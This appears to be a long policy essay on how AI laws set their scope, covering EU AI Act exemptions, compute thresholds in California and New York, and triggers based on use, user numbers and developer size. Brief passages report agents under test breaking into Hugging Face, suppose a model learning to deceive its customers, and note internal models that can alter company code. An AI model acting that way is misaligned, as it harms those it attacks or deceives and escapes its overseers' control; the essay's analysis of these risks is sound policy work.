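Not measuring a property is the hardest tactic to prove, because a firm that runs no test has no result to hide. A clause that applies only if a developer "knows" of an ability rewards ignorance, as would Metzinger's proposed ban on research into artificial consciousness. A duty to test removes that reward, but it has to apply to developers before anyone knows whether their models have the ability. Tests can also understate what a model can do, so a low score does not prove that it lacks an ability.

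### Article 6(3)

The EU AI Act lets some providers decide for themselves that a system is outside the high-risk rules. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 6(3), a system intended for one of these uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, and the Act accepts this if the system meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
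- It improves work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the wording of a letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate them or predict their behaviour. A program that scores applicants from their CVs will therefore usually remain high-risk. The exemption makes sense, because without it a tool that only translates application letters would be subject to the same rules as one that rejects applicants. The dispute has mostly been about who should be able to see a provider's reasons for claiming the exemption.

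In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed that a provider claiming the exemption should notify a national authority, which would have three months to object. The final Act instead required providers to document their assessment before selling the system and to register the system in a public EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty to reduce paperwork. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change in January 2026, arguing that it would reduce accountability and give providers a reason to claim the exemption when they should not.

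The European Union kept the registration duty in the July 2026 amendments, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but reduced the information required. The original list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, included the system's intended purpose, the condition the provider relied on, a short summary of the provider's reasons and the countries where the system was available. The amendments removed the summary and the countries.

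A member of the public will therefore be able to see that a provider claims its system performs a "narrow procedural task", but not the reasons for that claim. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment. Journalists, researchers and rejected applicants have no such right under the Act, though they may be the first to notice that a description doesn't fit the system. The change saves providers very little work, because they still have to write the assessment they would have summarised.

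The penalties also favour providers that make doubtful claims. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, an authority that disagrees with a provider can reclassify the system and order corrections, and the provider faces fines if it fails to make them. But under the text of Article 80, reproduced by activemind.legal, the provider faces a fine for the misclassification itself only if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. That motive will be difficult to prove if the provider has a plausible written assessment. This is close to the case in the worked example where the regulator can order compliance but not impose a fine, and where a new description costs €50,000 instead of €150,000.

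Fining every honest mistake would be harsh, given how unclear the four conditions are. A legislature could instead fine providers who leave facts they had out of their written assessment, such as evidence that customers were using the system to make decisions. An authority could establish the omission from documents, without proving a motive.

### The 2026 definition of a "safety component"

The AI Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The original definition of a safety component covered a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but the Act did not define "safety function".

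In 2026 the European Union added an explanation that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A recital adds that this purpose is "determined by the provider" and does not include functions related solely to user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation or convenience. The recital gives legal certainty as the reason for the change, stating that the old definition was not clear enough for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk.

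One objection is that the regulated company itself supplies the description that decides its legal status. "Automation" and "convenience" are also broad enough to describe almost any AI feature. A manufacturer might say that its software makes a lift more convenient without mentioning that it also stops the doors from closing on people.

The amended definition still covers components whose failure endangers people or property, so the provider's purpose is not the only test and that objection is not decisive. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new operative rules. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of functions such as automation and convenience, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

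If a law defines a safety component by whether its failure could injure people, a manufacturer cannot change the classification by marketing the product differently. Software that sends lifts to the busiest floors only wastes people's time if it fails, so it is probably excluded. Software that decides when the doors close could injure someone if it fails, so it is a safety component even if the manufacturer sells it as a way to shorten journeys.

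The remaining weakness is that the provider is the first to judge what effects a failure would have. The duty to document and register an exemption under Article 6(3) covers only systems on the list of high-risk uses, so a manufacturer that decides its software is not a safety component creates no similar public record. An outside assessor examining the product may find the software, but only by looking for it.

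Other critics think the amendments changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". That is a fair description of the new definition if the failure test works as written, because the definition clarifies one route into the high-risk category and leaves the other open.

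From 2 December 2026, the same amendments ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban is harder to avoid by redescribing the product. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to produce such images, or one whose design makes them a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result if the provider has no reasonable safeguards to prevent them. Calling the system a photo editor would not help. A provider that does not intend such images can stay outside the ban by adding safeguards that work, which is the kind of avoidance a legislature should want.

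### Claiming more to customers

Firms that play down a system's abilities to regulators often have reasons to exaggerate them to customers and investors. Tesla advertised "Full Self-Driving" while telling California's regulator that the driver had to keep watching the road. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he had said AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

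A drafter can make a firm's advertising count as evidence of what its product is for. The AI Act does this by defining a system's intended purpose to include uses described in the provider's sales materials. A firm that advertises automatic hiring decisions will then struggle to convince an authority that its software only prepares files, so it has to drop that selling point to stay outside the law's scope.

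A rule that counts a firm's advertising as evidence of what its product can do will sometimes cover a weak product whose maker boasts about it. This is fairly harmless, since the firm can correct the advertisement and its customers will be better informed. But advertising should not be the only evidence, because a firm that says nothing about a dangerous ability would then escape the rule. Words such as "intelligent" are also too vague to be strong evidence. The same caution applies when firms hint that their chatbots have feelings.

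### Evidence about AI firms

There is little evidence, even for 2025 and 2026, that AI firms change their systems, or how they describe them, in response to legal thresholds. Uber's argument in California is well documented, but Uber is only one company, and it lost. In New York, researchers could not tell how many employers were avoiding the hiring law. No studies of AI firms comparable to the Japanese or French ones are available, so the claim that AI firms will behave the same way is a prediction based on their incentives.

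Part of the reason is that Colorado's original AI Act never applied to anyone, and the EU's rules for listed high-risk uses do not start until December 2027. Another difficulty is that there are few advanced AI models. Ito and Sallee could detect a cluster because they had more than a thousand versions of cars each year. If three advanced AI models fell just below a legal limit, that could easily be a coincidence, or the developers might have had technical reasons for stopping there.

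The EU database could provide better evidence about ordinary AI products. Once providers register exemptions under Article 6(3), researchers will be able to count how many rely on each condition and check whether a system's description changed shortly before its provider claimed an exemption. A large number of exemptions would not prove abuse, because many tools do only clerical work. The deleted summaries would have helped researchers distinguish abuse from legitimate claims, and without the list of countries it will be harder to see whether providers claim more exemptions where enforcement is weak.

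## Training compute as a trigger

A firm can't change how much computation it used to train a model, though it can rewrite the product description. Several laws identify the models they treat as most dangerous by compute thresholds a hundred or a thousand times higher than the European Commission's criterion of 10^23 operations.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers use training compute because it has tracked capability fairly well. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published "scaling laws" for language models. They found that models get better at predicting text at a regular rate as developers add parameters, data and compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues from this relationship that regulators can use a compute threshold to identify models that deserve a closer look.

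The developer also knows the figure early, because it chooses the number of parameters and the amount of data before training starts. For two models that Meta released in 2024, the formula used earlier for Llama 2 gives:

- Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

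The first is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the second is nearly four times above it.

An inspector can check such an estimate against the hardware used. Meta reported that the larger model took about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which ran at roughly 40% of their top speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That comes to about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, within 20% of the first estimate. The inspector also needs to know which number format the developer used, since the same chip can run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

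California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires the state to review the law's definitions every year. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the reviewers must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that is to judge, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria and reasonably well on the third, if outsiders can see the developer's records. It does much worse on a criterion missing from the list, whether a developer can change its legal status without changing the risk.

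### The main thresholds

| Law or bill | Threshold | What follows from crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Safety duties and liability | Vetoed |
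| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publication and reporting duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties to California's | Enacted |

The executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations was a stopgap until the Commerce Department could write technical conditions. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, checked Epoch AI's database on 30 December 2024 and found no known model above that threshold. President Trump revoked the order three weeks later. The order's lower threshold for biological models would have applied to DNA models like Evo 2, which the EU's rules may miss.

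The European and Californian thresholds have different legal effects. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can try to convince the Commission that the model lacks the capabilities the Act is concerned with. In California, a model above 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier model" by definition, so its developer cannot make that argument. California and New York also use revenue to separate large developers from small ones, as MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* explains. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

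### What SB 1047 left out

California's first attempt, SB 1047, originally also covered models based on their performance. The May 2024 draft included any model reasonably expected to show "similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The clause was meant for developers who found ways to reach the same abilities with less compute.

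The draft's benchmark test would have been hard to apply. Since no known model had used that much compute by the end of 2024, an evaluator would have had to guess how a hypothetical model would score. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, and the draft did not name any. A developer deciding whether to start a training run could not have been sure whether the law would cover the resulting model.

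The final bill dropped the clause and required a training cost above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second needs about 69 million hours to do 10^26 operations. At the 2024 price of $2 an hour, that costs about $139 million, which is close to the $100 million threshold. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost about $69 million and fall outside the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that because a model had to meet both conditions, each condition could only reduce the number of models the law covered.

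The rule for modified models changed too. According to *SB 1047 is weakened*, an earlier set of amendments made anyone who modified a model responsible for it if they used more than 25% of the original compute. The final bill replaced the percentage with fixed amounts, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The compute figure is 30% of the compute used to train a model at the threshold but 3% for a model trained with ten times as much, so companies adapting the biggest models would have become responsible sooner than under the percentage rule.

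Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He framed the issue as whether to regulate by cost and number of computations or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He argued that small specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a sensitive setting. The $100 million condition did not answer this objection, because cost also measures the size of a training run.

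A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. The California Assembly's analysis describes the bill as much narrower than its predecessor, with a light-touch approach based on transparency. A rough threshold does less harm when crossing it means publishing documents than when it means liability for a disaster. The threshold still misses the small models Newsom was worried about. In the findings of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation.

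### A growing number of covered models

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper and developers spend more on it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how fast this would happen, using Epoch AI's records of 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. Their method has three steps:

1. They project the total compute for AI. One source suggested growth of 3.4 times a year and the historical record suggested 6.3. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, for a median of about 4.1.
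2. They assume that 40% of this compute goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes into running models and into experiments.
3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following past patterns, and count how many models would cross each threshold.

Figures from 2023 illustrate the third step. The largest model that year, Google's Gemini Ultra, was trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it used 90% of all training compute, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If each of them had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, there would have been six.

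The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Epoch AI counted about 30 and 2 such models in April 2025, so the median forecasts imply growth of more than fivefold and fortyfold in under four years. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

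These figures are not forecasts of how many models the laws will cover. Some models will never be sold in Europe or America, and it is unclear whether the EU Act treats image and video generators as general-purpose. On the other hand, companies that modify a covered model may have duties of their own, and Epoch's list leaves out models that aren't notable. The burden also depends on whether a duty applies to the company or to each model. A company with six covered models can write one safety framework for all of them, but SB 53 requires a transparency report for each.

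Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run. A law that covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the record compute would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year in their median forecast, which a regulator could manage. But a developer could not know in advance whether the law would cover its model, because a competitor's larger run might raise the threshold first. A model would also drop out of the law when somebody built a larger one, although it would be no safer than before.

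### Capable models below 10^26

The opposite error came to light on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and some used considerably less. Those below 10^26 included some models that had advanced the frontier. He said that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

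backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Models below 10^26 on that count are therefore outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though the definition includes later training.

The statement is qualified by "most", and Vladimir Nesov replied in the thread that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If so, California's law covers those models, and Anthropic counts as a frontier developer because of them. The company would not have to publish transparency reports for the rest of the Claude family.

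Nesov, a careful outside observer, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks that several of them were probably below 10^26. If so, his earlier guess put them on the wrong side of California's threshold. Epoch's counts depend on similar estimates when a company publishes nothing. Most large developers keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so the public mostly has to guess, although an inspector with access to the records can measure it well.

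McCandlish says that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A lower threshold would also cover smaller rivals, although a revenue test could exempt them from the heavier duties.

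Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP, may not help for long. In an example in Anthropic's safety policy, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years. By 2028, a fixed threshold may therefore cover dozens of models that are unremarkable by then and miss a few efficient ones that are more dangerous.

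McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for the law's failure to cover July's break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, which is separate from the compute threshold for models. The Act counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so a lower compute threshold might have made no difference.

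Some developers have looked for a measure that accounts for better algorithms. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set themselves common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in reply but objected to using loss on its own as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much more capable in that stage, whereas California's compute count would at least include the extra training.

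### Moving the work from training to use

A developer can also improve a trained model's results without more training compute, by using more inference compute on each answer. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best. Suppose a model writes a working program 5% of the time, and an automatic test can identify the programs that work. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

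Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that increasing inference compute 100 to 1,000 times above the usual economical level generally allows a developer to use about 100 times less training compute for the same performance. In mathematics and coding, where answers are often easy to check, they estimate that an increase of 100,000 to a million times can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training for a model answering in one pass might need only 10^24 with heavy use of inference.

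Using less compute in training and more per answer suits some users much better than others. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 10^14 operations, and a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 but uses a thousand times as much compute per answer. Each answer then takes 10^17 operations, and after about a billion answers the extra compute cancels out the saving in training. A popular chatbot gives that many answers within days, so its maker would do better to train the larger model. Someone planning a single cyberattack might need only a few thousand answers, and would use far less compute in total with the smaller model. A training-compute threshold therefore leaves the widest gap for rare, high-stakes uses.

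None of the threshold regimes that Ansari compares attaches a duty to inference. Pistillo and Villalobos want legislators to take inference into account when they calculate thresholds, but it is hard to see how a law would count it. Training ends at a definite point with a known total, but customers decide after release how much inference to buy. If a developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can set a maximum. A law could instead require developers to test a model at the highest inference setting they sell, but somebody would first have to decide which developers have that duty.

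### What the count should include

Inference is one of four gaps that Pistillo and Villalobos identify. In the other three, a developer builds on an earlier model.

| Technique | The gap | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The US order did not specify whether this compute counted | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reuse: a new model learns from an existing one, for example by imitating its answers (distillation) | If the older model is below the threshold, its contribution may not count | Allow for a saving of up to about 10 times |
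| Expansion: adding parameters to a trained model and continuing | Both the old and the new model can stay below the threshold | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% |
| Heavy inference: spending more on each answer | The thresholds ignore inference | Use the exchange rates above |

The 15% cut-off for fine-tuning, which spares small adaptations, comes from evidence that a language model's general performance improves by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once the extra training reaches 14.4% of the original. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is fine-tuned with another 12%, the total rises to just over 10^26, but the proposal would not count the addition and the model would stay below the threshold. California's SB 53 has no cut-off for a developer's own changes, so it would cover the same model.

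Unlike the other corrections, those for reuse and expansion add compute that nobody used. If expansion saves 76% of the compute, a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP counts as about 1.7 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. If it saves 20%, the same run counts as only 5 × 10^25, which is below it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. A developer and a regulator could each choose a defensible figure from that range and reach opposite conclusions. The main reason for counting operations was to avoid such disputes.

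A stricter counting rule would keep the measure simple by adding up every operation that went into a model, including the training of any earlier model it started from. This works well for expansion and fine-tuning but less well for distillation. All of a giant model's compute would count toward a small phone model trained to imitate it, and the small model might face duties that make little sense for it. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 limited this problem by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also mentions this figure in its comparison of state bills.

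Developers can also divide the work between companies. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) rules out the simplest version by defining several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. Two companies with an informal understanding would be harder to catch.

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that a threshold encourages providers to get below it without making their models less dangerous. Techniques for doing this exist. But every developer already wants to train more cheaply, so a capable model falling below 10^26 is poor evidence that its maker was avoiding the law. McCandlish's account of better algorithms is enough to explain Anthropic's figures without assuming avoidance. Whatever the developer's motive, the result for the public is the same, because the law doesn't cover the model.

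### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and say that regulators should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. They would use it as an initial filter. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and test its model, and the results would determine what else it had to do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise describes compute as a low-effort way to screen for developers that may need more scrutiny, and favors combining it with other measures. The legal research institute LawAI agreed in its comments on the report, calling compute the best available bar "even if it is imperfect". Ansari is much more critical of the thresholds but still thinks they are useful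 for pre-screening.

Using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covers too many models. If the filter catches a harmless model, the next stage can release it after a notification and some tests. The EU's presumption works roughly like this. The argument gives less support to California's law, under which a developer that crosses the threshold takes on all the duties for its class and no later test can remove them, although the duties are light.

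The first-filter defence is weaker against the complaint that the threshold misses capable models. A model below the threshold never reaches the second stage, so testing there cannot find it. The first-filter argument therefore supports a low threshold with modest initial duties. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models above it by the end of 2028, from 81 to 165. The extra burden seems reasonable for catching models like the ones McCandlish described, if the first duty is to send the regulator a notification and some test results.

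## Triggers based on use, reach and developer size

A law can also define its scope by facts outside the model, such as what people use it for, how many people use it or how large its developer is. For each, a drafter needs to ask which fact triggers the duty, who knows that fact and when, what the trigger misses and how a firm could avoid it.

### Lists of high-risk uses

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, warns that many organisations underestimate their exposure because they think only of regulated products. The list also covers ordinary business software for personnel, insurance and financial risk scoring. Colorado and several other American states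 have based laws or bills on a similar idea, the "consequential decision", which usually means a decision about someone's job, loan, housing, schooling or health care.

A hiring tool is easy to classify under either approach. Its developer designs it to rank applicants, advertises it to personnel departments and knows its intended use before the first sale. The employer also knows the intended use, and an inspector can check it in the advertising. Disputes remain over how much the tool influences the decision and whether its task is minor enough for an exemption.

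An AI agent has no such fixed use. Suppose an office manager asks one to tidy an inbox of 200 messages, 30 of which are job applications. The agent files ten of these under "promising" and twenty under "probably not". Filtering job applications is a use listed in Annex III, but the agent's developer doesn't know it has happened, and the manager may not notice. An hour later the same agent is booking flights, which Annex III doesn't list.

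The EU relies on the provider's own description of a general-purpose system. The Commission's draft guidelines count the system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026) calls this effectively a presumption and notes that many providers advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. However, reasonably foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of a system's intended purpose, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

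The provider of the inbox agent therefore has two options. If it advertises the agent for everything, the whole product is high-risk, although most customers only want help with email. If it excludes recruitment from all its materials, the product stays outside the high-risk rules, and an employer that uses it for recruitment anyway can take on the provider's duties, like the recruitment firm that builds on another company's model. Neither result closely matches the risk. A technical block that stops the agent from sorting job applications would be better evidence that recruitment is excluded than a sentence in the manual, and would also protect the applicants.

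Agents also make it harder to say what counts as the "system". According to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the draft guidelines assess split architectures as a whole, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk function among several components. But the guidelines don't define where one system ends and the next begins, so an agent that calls on a search engine, a calendar and two other agents could count as one system or five.

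### How far a "decision" extends

A list of uses can also cover too much. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to services such as banking and health care, or to opportunities such as employment. It defined "decision" broadly enough to include the small choices that lead up to a final one. A business might have needed an assessment to post a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the post, or to use a chatbot to draft the job description.

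Their example is a small business, which by their own account the bill would have exempted, but the argument applies equally to a larger one. The social media case is also less absurd than they suggest. Systems for placing targeted job advertisements are deliberately included in Annex III, because people who never see an advertisement cannot apply. The chatbot case is a better objection, because hardly anyone loses a job when software improves the wording of a vacancy.

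Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that examining how a model is used is the wrong way to find some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its customers will generally be unable to detect this and may be deceived themselves.

### Counting users

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, has stricter rules for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The AI Act uses reach as one of several criteria, listed in Annex XIII, for deciding whether a general-purpose model carries systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there, but a model that reaches this number is not automatically classified as carrying systemic risk.

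The number of users matters because some harms grow with it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations, and each user has ten conversations a month. It would give dangerous advice 450 times a month if it had 45 million users, but only about once every ten months if it had 10,000. A law about misleading or addictive chatbots therefore has good reason to concentrate on popular ones.

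A developer learns how many people use a model only after releasing it, which limits the duties that can depend on that number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that it is difficult to expect a developer to follow rules about its training data if it discovers only after deployment that they apply. The number of users can also be unavailable when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can download and copy them without having to register.

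A company that keeps good records may still dispute who should be counted as a user. The online fashion shop Zalando challenged its designation under the Digital Services Act, arguing that only customers who saw goods from outside sellers should count. It put their number at about 31 million. The EU's General Court ruled against Zalando in 2025, holding that the Commission could count all 83 million of its users because the company could not identify which of them had seen those goods. AI developers will have similar arguments about whether to count people who use a model through another company's app.

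Thresholds based on user numbers miss dangerous models that few people can use. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic first shared its Claude Mythos model only with selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, because it considered the cybersecurity risks so severe. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a preview version completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time. A test based on reach would have ranked the model below an ordinary homework helper, even though one criminal with access to such a model could do more damage than a million pupils using the homework helper.

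A firm could try to stay below a user threshold by dividing its service into several brands, so the law should count their users together. If the firm instead turns new customers away, it exposes fewer people to the harm the law targets, and the legislature has little reason to object.

### The size of the developer

California's SB 53 combines a developer's size with the compute threshold. A company is a "large frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold and it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send summaries of certain risks to the state, while smaller ones have lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act has an equivalent revenue test.

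A company records its revenue in its accounts and auditors check it, so revenue is harder to misstate than the headcounts that French companies put on their tax forms. Because the law also counts affiliates' revenue, a developer cannot escape coverage just by moving its sales to a subsidiary.

A revenue test can apply too late, because income can arrive long after the risk. A company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028. A laboratory supported by investors might have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product to sell.

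Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on spending instead. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A well-funded laboratory without customers could meet this test, and because planned spending counts, the law could apply before the developer spends the money.

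They argue mainly that many of the risks come from the company as a whole rather than from any one model, so a law about individual models would be poorly suited to them. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method that the company had failed to protect. An employee might sabotage the company's security systems. A company might also have one model that is good at acting independently but lacks knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. Together, the two might be more dangerous than either alone.

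One argument for regulating AI developers rests on a comparison with banking. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law often regulates the institution. Drug law mostly regulates the product, because nothing the manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory is likely to make it more dangerous. Leading AI companies are more like banks, because they keep changing their models and running them for customers.

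Regulating the company also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. A law that requires a report for each new model has to say whether a small adjustment to an existing model counts as one. A law that regulates developers could instead require the company to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found, and sooner if it is about to take an especially risky step.

However, their clause still depends on disputed properties, because it counts only research aimed at models that can do "a wide range of intellectual tasks" and show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Accountants would have to decide which projects fit that description, and would face the same dispute about generality. This matters less for a company that spends $20 billion on chatbots than for one that spends $1.1 billion on a mixture of chatbots, robots and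 advertising software.

A company could also try to avoid regulation by dividing its research among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related firms as one, using tests such as those for common control in banking. They add that very few companies can claim to be at the frontier of AI, so it would be obvious if one tried this. That second argument is persuasive for now, but it depends on the number of frontier companies staying small.

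### Small firms, large firms and their models

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a few weeks earlier. It called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. It cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rivalled those of much larger American firms. The report also warned that a size threshold could cover huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

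The table applies three size tests to invented firms. The biology firm has 40 employees and $20 million in revenue, and has adapted an existing model to design viruses. The supermarket chain has $60 billion in revenue and a small model that predicts milk sales. The AI laboratory earns and spends billions and has trained models above SB 53's compute threshold, but the product considered here only corrects spelling.

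| Firm and model | Revenue above $500 million | SB 53's test for large developers | $1 billion a year on advanced AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology firm, dangerous model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Supermarket chain, harmless model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI laboratory, harmless model | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The supermarket is a problem only for the first test. The California Report objected to "customary" measures of size that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and both SB 53 and Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause add a condition about AI, so the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Covering the AI laboratory is not necessarily a mistake either, because the law can require the company to look after its security and report on its riskier work without imposing any duties on the spelling program.

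None of the tests covers the biology firm, and lowering the thresholds would not help much. A revenue threshold of $10 million would include it along with thousands of harmless companies, while a similar firm with revenue of $5 million would still fall below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that size tests would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers. They say they have no very good answer, but suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. The EU's AI Act could also miss the biology firm. Slaughter and May call it "quite conceivable" that a company could launch a highly disruptive specialised model entirely outside the Act's systemic-risk rules.

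### The Hugging Face break-in

Many laws start to apply when a company sells or releases a system, but a company can also use a model only among its own staff, which researchers call internal deployment. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and may be able to change the company's code or start training runs.

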